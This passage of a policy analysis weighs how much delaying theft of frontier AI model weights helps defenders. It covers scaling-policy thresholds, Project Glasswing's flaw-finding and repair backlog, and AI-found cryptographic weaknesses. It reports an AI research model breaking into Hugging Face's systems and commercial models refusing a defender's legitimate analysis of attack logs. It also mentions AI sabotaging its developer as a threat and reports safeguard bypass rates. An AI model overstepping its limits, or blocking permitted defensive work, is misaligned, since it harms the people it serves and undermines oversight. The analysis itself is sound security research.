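| Alder | 1 January 2027 | No | 1 July 2027 |
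| Birch | 1 April 2027 | Yes | 1 October 2027 |
| Cedar | 1 July 2027 | Yes, slightly faster | 1 January 2028 |

A thief with ongoing access who needs a month to copy each model gets Birch on 1 May. The thief can then threaten the grid five months earlier than it could have without stealing.

Now suppose better security delays each theft by a month. The thief waits until March for Alder, and spends February with a somewhat worse programming assistant. It waits until June for Birch, and loses one of its five dangerous months. The wait for Cedar makes little difference to it, because it already has Birch. If a month of being able to attack the grid does 20 times as much harm as a month of ordinary improvement, the delay to Birch is worth ten times as much as the other two delays together.

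If a thief can break in only once, a short delay can make the theft worse. A thief who breaks in on 15 March takes Alder. If better security delays the break-in to 15 April, the thief takes Birch instead, five and a half months before it would have had a substitute. Delaying the break-in is therefore less reliable than making the dangerous model itself slow to copy. This isn't a good argument for weak security, though, since a thief who succeeded in March would probably try again.

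### Which thresholds the companies have set

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that ties the protection of weights to what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still listed by Anthropic as current on 2 December. For each threshold, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

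| Threshold | What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommended protection of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Keep at least its present "ASL-3" protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| New biological or chemical weapons (CB-2) | Replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use | Roughly RAND level 4 |
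| Automated AI research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, and logging of all critical AI development | Roughly RAND level 4 |

Another threshold in the policy concerns models that might sabotage their developer's work, not theft. There is none for hacking.

Anthropic first applied the set of protections it calls ASL-3 in May 2025. Its planned controls include requiring several people to approve access to the weights, making that access temporary, and planting fake weights to expose intruders. The standard does not cover theft by skilled insiders or by employees working for a foreign state.

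Anthropic recommends RAND level 4 for the two more dangerous thresholds, but that level is not meant to stop a leading state's top-priority operations. A model that could replace rare weapons experts might well become a top priority, so even this protection might only delay its theft.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, has two levels of danger in three areas.

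| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help |
| Hacking | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
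| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI must meet its own security standard for a model rated High in any area. The standard consists of practices such as restricting access and monitoring systems. OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases such a model. A Critical model requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A forum commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticised the company for not having worked out what those safeguards would be. This gap is serious because a thief can steal a model before it is released.

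The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND security level for each capability threshold: level 2 for models that substantially help with weapons of mass destruction or severe cyberattacks, level 3 for models that markedly accelerate AI progress, and level 4 for models that could do all the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. Level 2 isn't designed to stop states, so it would not delay one for long. The framework therefore recommends stronger protection for a model that can speed up AI research than for one that is dangerous mainly because it can hack.

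### What changed in 2026

AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary in a database of AI policies, explains that the older version of Anthropic's policy required the company to upgrade its safeguards when a model crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It kept a list of the measures each threshold calls for, but said it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if careful companies paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

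That reasoning applies more strongly to pausing than to securing weights. A company can protect its weights better without stopping its training, although strict security slows researchers down. A rival's poor security makes good security pointless only if the rival has an equally dangerous model to steal.

Anthropic has also changed how it thinks about theft. In May 2025 it argued that many people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak, a general method of defeating a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also expected the main danger from automated research to be AI systems sabotaging their developer. The 2026 recommendations for new weapons and automated research explicitly cover stolen weights.

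Anthropic adjusted the thresholds in three later revisions. In April it clarified that "doubling" AI progress meant doubling the pace at which models improve, not the productivity of researchers. In May it rewrote the threshold for new weapons. In July it decided that AI would not meet the research threshold if it only made up for a slowdown from other causes, keeping overall progress constant.

OpenAI made its changes in response to a particular model. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) run and was preparing another version of its framework.

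### Biology

Anthropic's May 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 says the company released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices with weapons. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, as having reached the CB-1 threshold.

The CB-2 threshold is harder to judge. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, had not reached it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the threshold in September, with some uncertainty, and that Mythos 5.2 had not in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

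The danger of a theft depends on what the model can do without safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong safeguards for biology and hacking so that anyone can use it. A thief who copied the weights would therefore get the more dangerous version.

Laboratory evidence suggests the CB-1 threshold may be less alarming than it sounds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet-only group completed the core set of tasks, which is not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis estimated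 that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but with a range of 0.7 to 2.6.

The trial's results are therefore compatible with either no benefit or a considerable one. So few people in either group finished all the tasks that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completion. The models it tested are now more than a year old, but they date from about when Anthropic first applied ASL-3, so the company probably acted before its models made much practical difference to novices.

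A model that has crossed only CB-1 would add little to what a state can already do, because a state can employ trained biologists. Its theft by a state would matter mainly if the state passed the model on or lost control of it. CB-2 is different because it concerns expertise that even a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs might lack. Mythos 5.2 is close enough to CB-2 that Anthropic is unsure whether its successors will cross it, so the date of a theft may soon matter much more for biology than it does now.

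The date of a theft may have stopped mattering for the oldest models in this group. By November 2025, Moonshot's open-weight models had reached the general score of Claude Opus 4.1, the successor to Opus 4. A general score can't show whether their knowledge of biology kept pace, but if it did, a thief could have downloaded a substitute for Opus 4 by then.

### Hacking and codebreaking

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached its Critical threshold for hacking. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Its response to the Astra assessment included stronger encryption and protection of the weights, isolated test environments and restricted network access.

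Codebreaking is a more specific example of what a new ability can do. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a method of making digital signatures. These signatures prove who sent a message or issued a program. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that resist quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review.

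The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

Nobody was using HAWK, so a thief with the same model could not have broken into anything with this attack. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April and published the attack in late July. A state that stole the model in April would have had more than three months to find the flaw first. It might then have kept the flaw secret and waited for governments to adopt a standard it knew how to weaken. Anthropic's publication would have ended that plan, but if no one else had looked for the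 flaw, a few months with the model could have given the state years of advantage.

At that price, a shortage of chips would hardly have hindered the thief. A lack of expertise might have, because the model did not work alone, and a single success doesn't show how often it would succeed against other schemes.

The harm from such a discovery also depends on what the attacker breaks. Users can replace a weak signature scheme, and forged signatures then stop working. But if an attacker breaks an encryption scheme, it can read messages it recorded years earlier, even if everyone switches schemes the next day.

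### AI research

A model can meet Anthropic's research threshold in two ways, and the company's models are much closer to one than to the other. The first is to be capable of replacing the company's whole research staff. According to its system card, Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to this. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, although it judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

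The second way is "dramatic acceleration", which means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

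*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed in the autumn. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says the model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, in the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the second is based on what the company expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models have done.

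Others think Anthropic may have crossed the threshold earlier. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than twofold, but METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted evidence.

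The dispute is thus over whether the pace had slightly less or slightly more than doubled, a difference that doesn't matter to a thief. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its wider assessment, METR concluded that AI probably caused most of the speed-up and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. A state that stole these models could expect real help with its own research, though how much would depend on its chips. This does not establish whether such help could decide a contest between states.

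### Lasting and temporary dangers

A model that can design a biological weapon stays dangerous no matter how many other people have a similar model, but one that speeds up AI research gives a state an advantage only while its rivals lack something similar. A model that can hack falls between these cases, because once a flaw is repaired, no attacker can use it.

If the danger is lasting, delaying the theft only postpones the risk. Suppose a stolen model creates a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each month, and the thief would have a substitute after seven months. A three-month delay avoids a risk of about 3 per cent, but from the seventh month onwards the monthly risk is the same with or without the delay. The delay reduces that later risk only if someone uses it to build a lasting defence, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

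The number of people with access also matters more for lasting dangers. A theft by one state gives one more government the ability, while an open-weight release gives it to everyone, including groups that want to cause as much harm as possible. For biology, the date of the first open-weight model above the threshold may therefore matter more than the date of any theft.

The value of a temporary advantage depends on how far apart the rivals are. Delaying the theft of a research model therefore protects a developer's advantage in AI research only if the developer uses the model in the meantime. A thief who gets the model three months late starts three months behind a developer that has used it throughout, but the delay gives no lead to a developer that has left it unused.

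### What if nobody notices the threshold in time?

Nobody can say exactly when a model crosses a threshold, which weakens all of this. A developer can't save its best protection for Birch if it can't tell which of its models is Birch. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research twice within five months of rewriting its policy. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research, partly because a survey on the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic first warned in its prospectus that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

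This uncertainty is a good reason to strengthen security early. Suppose strong protection takes nine months to build, and the developer learns on 1 May 2027 that Birch has crossed the threshold. If it starts work then, it finishes on 1 February 2028, four months after the thief would have had a substitute. To protect Birch from its first day, it has to start on 1 July 2026, six months before it finishes Alder, the earlier model. If the work takes years, as RAND thought some of it might, the developer has to start before anyone can tell which model will be dangerous.

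Early protection slows research, though, and a developer that treats every model as possibly dangerous slows its work even on the harmless ones. It makes sense to introduce the less burdensome measures for all models and to add the more burdensome ones when the developer can no longer rule out that a threshold is near. Anthropic applied roughly this rule to Opus 4, and OpenAI applied it to Astra.

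Even this rule can take effect too late to protect a new model. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests. The next day it announced that it was pausing any internal work with the model that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements, so some of that work had evidently been going on under weaker protection. An intruder already inside OpenAI's systems that week would have had a chance to copy Astra before the new controls were complete.

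## What can defenders do with a few months of exclusive access?

Defenders who get a powerful hacking model before attackers do can fix many software flaws, but so far they have found flaws much faster than they have fixed them. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a head start of about five months over users of freely available models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed hundreds of flaws in a short time, but the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software could not keep up with the reports of flaws.

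An exclusive-access window is a period in which chosen defenders have a model and attackers have neither it nor a substitute. Suppose a developer gives defenders its model one month after training ends, and a hostile state would have a substitute six months after training ends. If the state steals the model at two months, the window lasts one month. Each further month of delay adds a month to the window, up to a total of five. If the developer never lets defenders use the model, they can still prepare during the delay, but without their best tool.

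### Preparing before a capability spreads

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why periods of exclusive access begin and end. The developers with the most computing power reach a new capability first, and others can afford it once better training methods make it cheaper. If the cost falls 16-fold a year, training that costs $100 million today will cost about $6 million in a year and $400,000 in two.

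In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner argues from the same pattern that society should use the time before a dangerous ability spreads, an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for it. A government can follow the most advanced AI by watching the few companies with enormous data centres. But to keep one particular ability out of everyone's hands, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, it must control more and more people as that ability gets cheaper. Toner thinks such controls would be ineffective and a threat to freedom.

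Many of the preparations that Toner suggests don't require AI. Governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure, plan for recovery from large cyberattacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. A year earlier, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a similar case, calling adaptation a crucial complement to restrictions on AI systems themselves.

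Toner gives two ways to lengthen a buffer. One is to delay the spread of the ability, for instance by keeping new models private for a time. The other is to forecast the ability earlier, so that preparation can start before any model has it. Forecasting has an advantage against theft, because a thief cannot shorten the preparation time before the model existed.

Toner also doubts that buffers will always be long enough. A new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without a new release. And infrastructure companies might find it extremely hard to change their practices in time.

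Toner's argument is mainly about terrorists and criminals, who have to wait until an ability is widely available. A state that steals a model gets the ability sooner, while everyone else still has to wait. Delaying the theft therefore matters most for targets that a state would attack, such as government networks and power grids. It does less for a hospital whose main worry is criminals, unless the state passes the stolen model on.

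### Who received Mythos Preview, and what they found

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, but it gave about 50 organisations access so they could search for flaws in software that much of the world relies on. The partners included Cisco, which makes network equipment, and at least one bank.

The first results appeared on 22 May in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

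In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. In October the company merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for security professionals and set up three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

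Two hundred organisations are few compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thinks will probably need access to the best tools. But many people benefit from a repair without having the model. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer.

### How many flaws were repaired

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows where the work slowed down. Its third row counts every real flaw among those checked, while the other rows count only flaws that the model or a human reviewer rated high or critical.

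| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported a serious flaw | 6,202 |
| Security specialists checked the report | 1,752 |
| The flaw was real | 1,587 |
| The flaw was as serious as the model thought | 1,094 |
| Anthropic told the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers repaired it | 75 |

The reports to maintainers include 175 unchecked ones, which some maintainers had asked for directly. About nine in ten of the checked reports described real flaws, so false reports took up little of the specialists' time. But the specialists had checked fewer than a third of the serious reports, and the maintainers had repaired only 14 per cent of the flaws they knew about, with some asking Anthropic to slow down.

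One of the repaired flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptographic library used in billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an attack that would have let a criminal set up a fake banking website that looked genuine to visitors. Finding a flaw like this before attackers do is a clear benefit of exclusive access.

By autumn the repairs had fallen further behind. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, examined Anthropic's public list of flaws in open-source software in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). On 2 November the list contained 37,966 findings, and Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. Since 8 September the list had grown by almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck considers this a failure.

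The ratio of 217 to 37,966 exaggerates the failure, though. Most of the findings were candidates that maintainers had not yet heard about, so they could not have repaired them. The list also omits many repairs. VulnCheck itself counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed. Later in November, Anthropic reported 629 confirmed repairs out of 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is about 12 per cent, close to the share in May, although the May figure covered only serious flaws.

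Outsiders can't see most of the repairs that partners make to their own products. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's count against Anthropic's list and pointed out that the list covers only open-source software. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own products and quietly repairs it, the list doesn't change. The 10,000 serious flaws that partners had found by May are therefore probably the larger part of the project, but nobody outside can tell how many are still unrepaired.

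VulnCheck also doubts that the flaws matter much to attackers, because it knows of attacks on only two of the 442. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 442 flaws have been published, usually together with a repair, and an attacker would prefer unpublished ones. A state that used an unpublished flaw would also try to keep the attack secret.

A better criticism concerns the quality of the reports. The maintainers of curl, a very common tool for transferring data, examined 25 of 34 published reports. They rejected 19 and judged the other six to be of low severity. But those reports came from a newer Anthropic service that sends findings to maintainers without human review, so we can't infer much from them about the reviewed reports. They do show that when a developer skips the review to save time, the maintainers have to do it instead.

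### How long the window lasted

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as good as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 came close in less than four. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks without human help. It describes the two models as similar in this respect, while *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) puts GLM-5.3 slightly behind.

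CAISI had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, so defenders' window against ordinary attackers lasted at most about five months and ten days from the launch of Glasswing. GLM-5.3's safeguards did not extend that window by much. Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, though the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

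It is less clear when another closed model first matched Mythos Preview. OpenAI's warning about Astra in early August suggests that OpenAI had caught up within four months, perhaps much sooner. This shortened defenders' window less than an open-weight release would have, because OpenAI also controlled who could use its model. In early September, OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

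On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 others warned in an open letter of a "limited window" to strengthen defences. Axios interpreted this as months in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared three weeks later.

The same dates determine how much it would have been worth to delay a theft of Mythos Preview. If a state had stolen the model in the first week of Glasswing, the partners would have had almost no lead over that state. A theft in July would have given them a lead of about three months. From mid-September, delaying the theft further would have done little to protect the partners, because the state could have downloaded GLM-5.3.

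### Repair times and the window

On average, maintainers needed two weeks to repair a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. A window of 163 days is more than 11 times as long, which is enough time to repair an individual flaw but not to clear the backlog of candidate flaws. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates in open-source software and had reviewed about 6,000 of them by hand in six months, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). At that pace, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years, and the list was growing by more than 6,000 a month.

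Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool for businesses, customers used a weaker public model to repair more than 2,100 flaws. Some were minor, so the number is not directly comparable with the 75 serious open-source repairs. But Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the fact that employees can change their company's code at once, while outsiders have to convince a busy volunteer to accept a repair.

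AI can shorten some of these steps. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to write repairs and to check new code before release. If models also become reliable at confirming each other's findings, the two-year queue could shrink quickly. A repair also has to reach users' machines. A browser updates itself, but the operator of a power station may have to test an update for a long time before installing it. During that time, a published repair can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was.

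The number of repairs is also an imperfect measure of safety. An attacker who needs only one flaw can still break into a program if its owner has repaired nine out of ten. But Mythos Preview's more sophisticated attacks combine several flaws. If an attack depends on three, repairing any one of them stops it. Defenders can also repair the most dangerous flaws first, so 12 per cent of the repairs may bring more than 12 per cent of the benefit.

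The software industry has usually given maintainers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. From January 2027, Anthropic will wait only 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the older rule assumed nobody else would find the same flaw soon. Now, a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another.

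VulnCheck's figures support this. Between September and November, the number of findings that Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670. Some may already have been in older records, so the true rise was probably less sudden. But if other people are finding the same flaws, some of those people may be attackers, and defenders can lose their head start on a particular flaw before anyone has stolen the model or built a substitute.

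Thirty days is about twice the average repair time, so the new deadline is realistic for a single flaw. It is much harder to meet for a project that receives dozens of reports at once. Anthropic says it will agree on a pace with maintainers first and make exceptions for flaws in critical infrastructure or shared technical standards, which can take longer to fix.

The US government has tried to deal with the queue directly through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run jointly with companies, which the White House announced on 14 July 2026. It is meant to receive flaws found by AI, verify them, rank them by urgency and pass them to the people who can repair them. The idea is sensible, because Glasswing slowed down at verification and sorting. In the announcement, the White House said that Gold Eagle had begun to take in and rank findings, but gave no figures for repairs or how long they took.

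Governments could also get access to models earlier. Reports in August 2026 described a voluntary 30-day government review of AI models. This would help defenders only if they could use the model, or at least its findings, during the review.

### Cryptography and a deadline in 2027

In December 2026, defenders got a window with a clearer task. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government, and are keeping their methods and discovery dates secret. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and was designed to resist quantum computers.

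Defenders therefore need to switch to the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to do so several years from now, but will finish in the first half of 2027, switching their critical systems first. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, had already backed the government's call for a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but the statement sets no date for the rest of the internet.

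Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, devised a simple test for whether such a switch will come in time. He was thinking of quantum computers, but it works for any future way of breaking encryption. Some secrets are at risk if:

x + y > z

Here x is how long the information must stay secret, y is how long the switch takes, and z is how long until an attacker can break the old encryption. The test includes x because an attacker can record messages and keep them until the old encryption can be broken. A message sent on the last day before the switch is finished must stay unreadable for x months after that, until x + y months from now.

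Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves just under seven months, so y is about seven for them. Nobody has published a value for z. The table assumes that an attacker could use the weaknesses after 12 months, or after 15 if better security delays the theft of the model or the findings by three months.

| What the encryption protects | x | x + y | z = 12 months | z = 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
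| A one-time login code | Almost 0 | 7 months | Safe | Safe |
| Plans for a company merger | 6 months | 13 months | Last month's messages exposed | Safe |
| Medical records | 10 years | 127 months | Exposed | Exposed |

In this example, the three-month delay protects the merger plans but not the medical records, which are still sensitive when the attacker reads them three months later. Only a faster switch helps with long-lived secrets. If the companies finish a month earlier, an attacker who records their messages gets a month less of readable material, however long he waits, but nothing can protect the records he has already copied.

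The same test gives a different result for digital signatures. A forged signature stops working once users have replaced the old method, so x is close to zero, and the switch only has to finish before the attack becomes possible. The companies have not named the methods affected by the December weaknesses. Seven months may be plenty if only signatures are affected, but if encryption is affected, some harm may already be unavoidable.

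How much a theft delay would add to z is also uncertain. A thief with one of the unreleased models would still have to find the weaknesses, although knowing they exist makes the search more attractive. The thief could skip the search by getting the researchers' notes, and slowing the copying of large files would hardly protect a few pages of mathematics. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models.

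Other developers might find the weaknesses themselves. In their joint statement, the companies give this as a reason to hurry, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs." If followers lag by four to seven months, z could be under a year even without a theft. But the companies also say that the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public, which suggests that using them is still difficult. Johnson (2026) likewise concluded in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that no collapse of cryptography is imminent.

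The defenders were lucky in their timing. In July, after Anthropic had published its attack on HAWK, Willison quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes. The move to post-quantum methods had already begun, and researchers were still testing the candidates. Replacing the internet's cryptography takes years, but in December the replacement at least existed. Green's optimism is justified only if AI doesn't break the new methods too.

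### The chance that defenders finish first

A window is useful only if defenders finish something before it closes. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance of this. A developer gives its model to selected defenders immediately and releases it to everyone after T years. The defenders succeed if they put a protection into use before the public release and before the adversary gets a substitute:

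chance = m/(m + s) × (1 − exp(−(m + s)T))

The defenders' deployment rate, m, is the average number of times a year they would complete such a protection. The adversary's acquisition rate, s, is the average number of times a year it would get a substitute, by theft or otherwise. The first part of the formula is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second part is the chance that either side finishes before the time limit.

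Commey sets m at 2.5 a year and s at 0.95 a year, so defenders need just under five months on average and the adversary needs almost 13. The table also includes a faster adversary, with s at 3, who needs four months on average. Four months is closer to the current lag of open-weight models in hacking.

| Time until public release | Chance of success, s = 0.95 | Chance of success, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
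| 1 month | 18% | 17% |
| 3 months | 42% | 34% |
| 6 months | 60% | 43% |
| 12 months | 70% | 45% |
| No public release | 72% | 45% |

With one month, the chance is low against either adversary, because the defenders rarely finish so soon. With six months, the adversary's speed matters much more. Keeping the model from the public beyond six months barely helps against the faster adversary, who usually has a substitute by then.

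Better security lowers s, because theft is one way to get a substitute. If it cuts s from 3 to 1.5, the chance of success with a six-month window rises from 43 to 54 per cent. If the defenders work twice as fast instead, it rises to 61 per cent. Hiring people to review and repair flaws can therefore help defence more than a large improvement in the developer's security. In Commey's extreme example of slow defenders, with m at 0.5 and s at 4, they have an 11 per cent chance of success in a one-year window.

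Commey chose all these inputs as illustrations rather than estimating them from data, and lists the time from getting a model to deploying a protection among the quantities that nobody has measured. The formula assumes that the chance of finishing is the same in every month. Defenders need some minimum time to write, test and install a repair, so the formula probably overstates the chance of finishing in a very short window. It also treats each adversary's progress as random and independent of the others', but the release of GLM-5.3 gave every attacker a substitute on the same day.

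The formula also describes a single protection as either finished or not. Glasswing involved thousands of such races, and m may have varied too much between them for an average to be informative. It was high for a flaw in Firefox, where the defenders won easily, but may have been close to zero for a flaw in a small open-source project with one overworked maintainer.

### When withholding delays the wrong people

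Commey's main objection to exclusive access is that it may hold back defenders more than it holds back capable attackers. A state can steal a model, distil it or pay an intermediary for access. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a software library usually can't and has to wait for a public release, so the attackers have the capability for longer than these defenders do. In Commey's model, this happens whenever s is greater than the rate at which the excluded defenders get a substitute.

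In Commey's illustrative figures, excluded defenders get a substitute at a rate of 0.7 a year, or after 17 months on average. After a year of restriction, 61 per cent of sophisticated adversaries and 50 per cent of these defenders would have a substitute. An immediate public release would give the model to the 39 per cent of adversaries and the 50 per cent of defenders who would otherwise still have no substitute after that year.

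This is not enough to make release the better choice. A release also helps opportunistic attackers, who lack the money and skill to get a substitute on their own and so would gain almost the full benefit. A developer also cannot take back an open-weight model. And a release can help the adversary more than the defenders. If the adversary's rate is 0.2 and the defenders' is 1.5, a release adds almost four times as much to the adversary's ability as to the defenders' after a year.

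Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions about costs, benefits and speeds. The policies were permanent control, a window for defenders followed by a public release, immediate release of the weights with safeguards, and immediate release with hardly any safeguards. Release with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of the combinations, the defenders' window in 31, permanent control in 18 and release with hardly any safeguards in 7. These shares are not probabilities, and they change with the range of assumptions. Permanent control won in 32 per cent of cases with a wider range and in only 8 per cent with a narrower one. Which policy was best depended on how fast attackers find substitutes and how much harm opportunistic attackers would do.

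An incident in July 2026 shows how controls on a model can hinder defenders. An AI agent broke into part of the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that one of its own research models, which it was using in internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible. OpenAI said it could have acted sooner to prevent the break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

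To find out what had happened, Hugging Face wanted AI agents to go through more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands and looked like preparations for a crime. The team then finished the analysis by running the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the sensitive records away from outside companies.

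The incident supports part of Commey's objection. Safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked a legitimate defender during an emergency, and a freely available model solved the problem. But Hugging Face had access to the commercial models, so the obstacle was the models' safeguards, not a decision to withhold the models. A single case doesn't show how often such refusals happen, and nobody has measured how long this one delayed the response. Hugging Face recommended that commercial models keep their safeguards and that defenders keep a tested model of their own in reserve.

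The objection applies less to securing the weights than to withholding the model. A developer can guard the weights closely and still let thousands of defenders use the model through its own servers, so better protection against theft slows the state without slowing the hospital. Security conflicts with defenders' access only when they need a copy on their own machines, as Hugging Face did, or when strict security requirements keep smaller organisations out. Partners that joined Glasswing in June had to meet such requirements before Anthropic gave them access, which may have excluded some of the organisations with the weakest defences.

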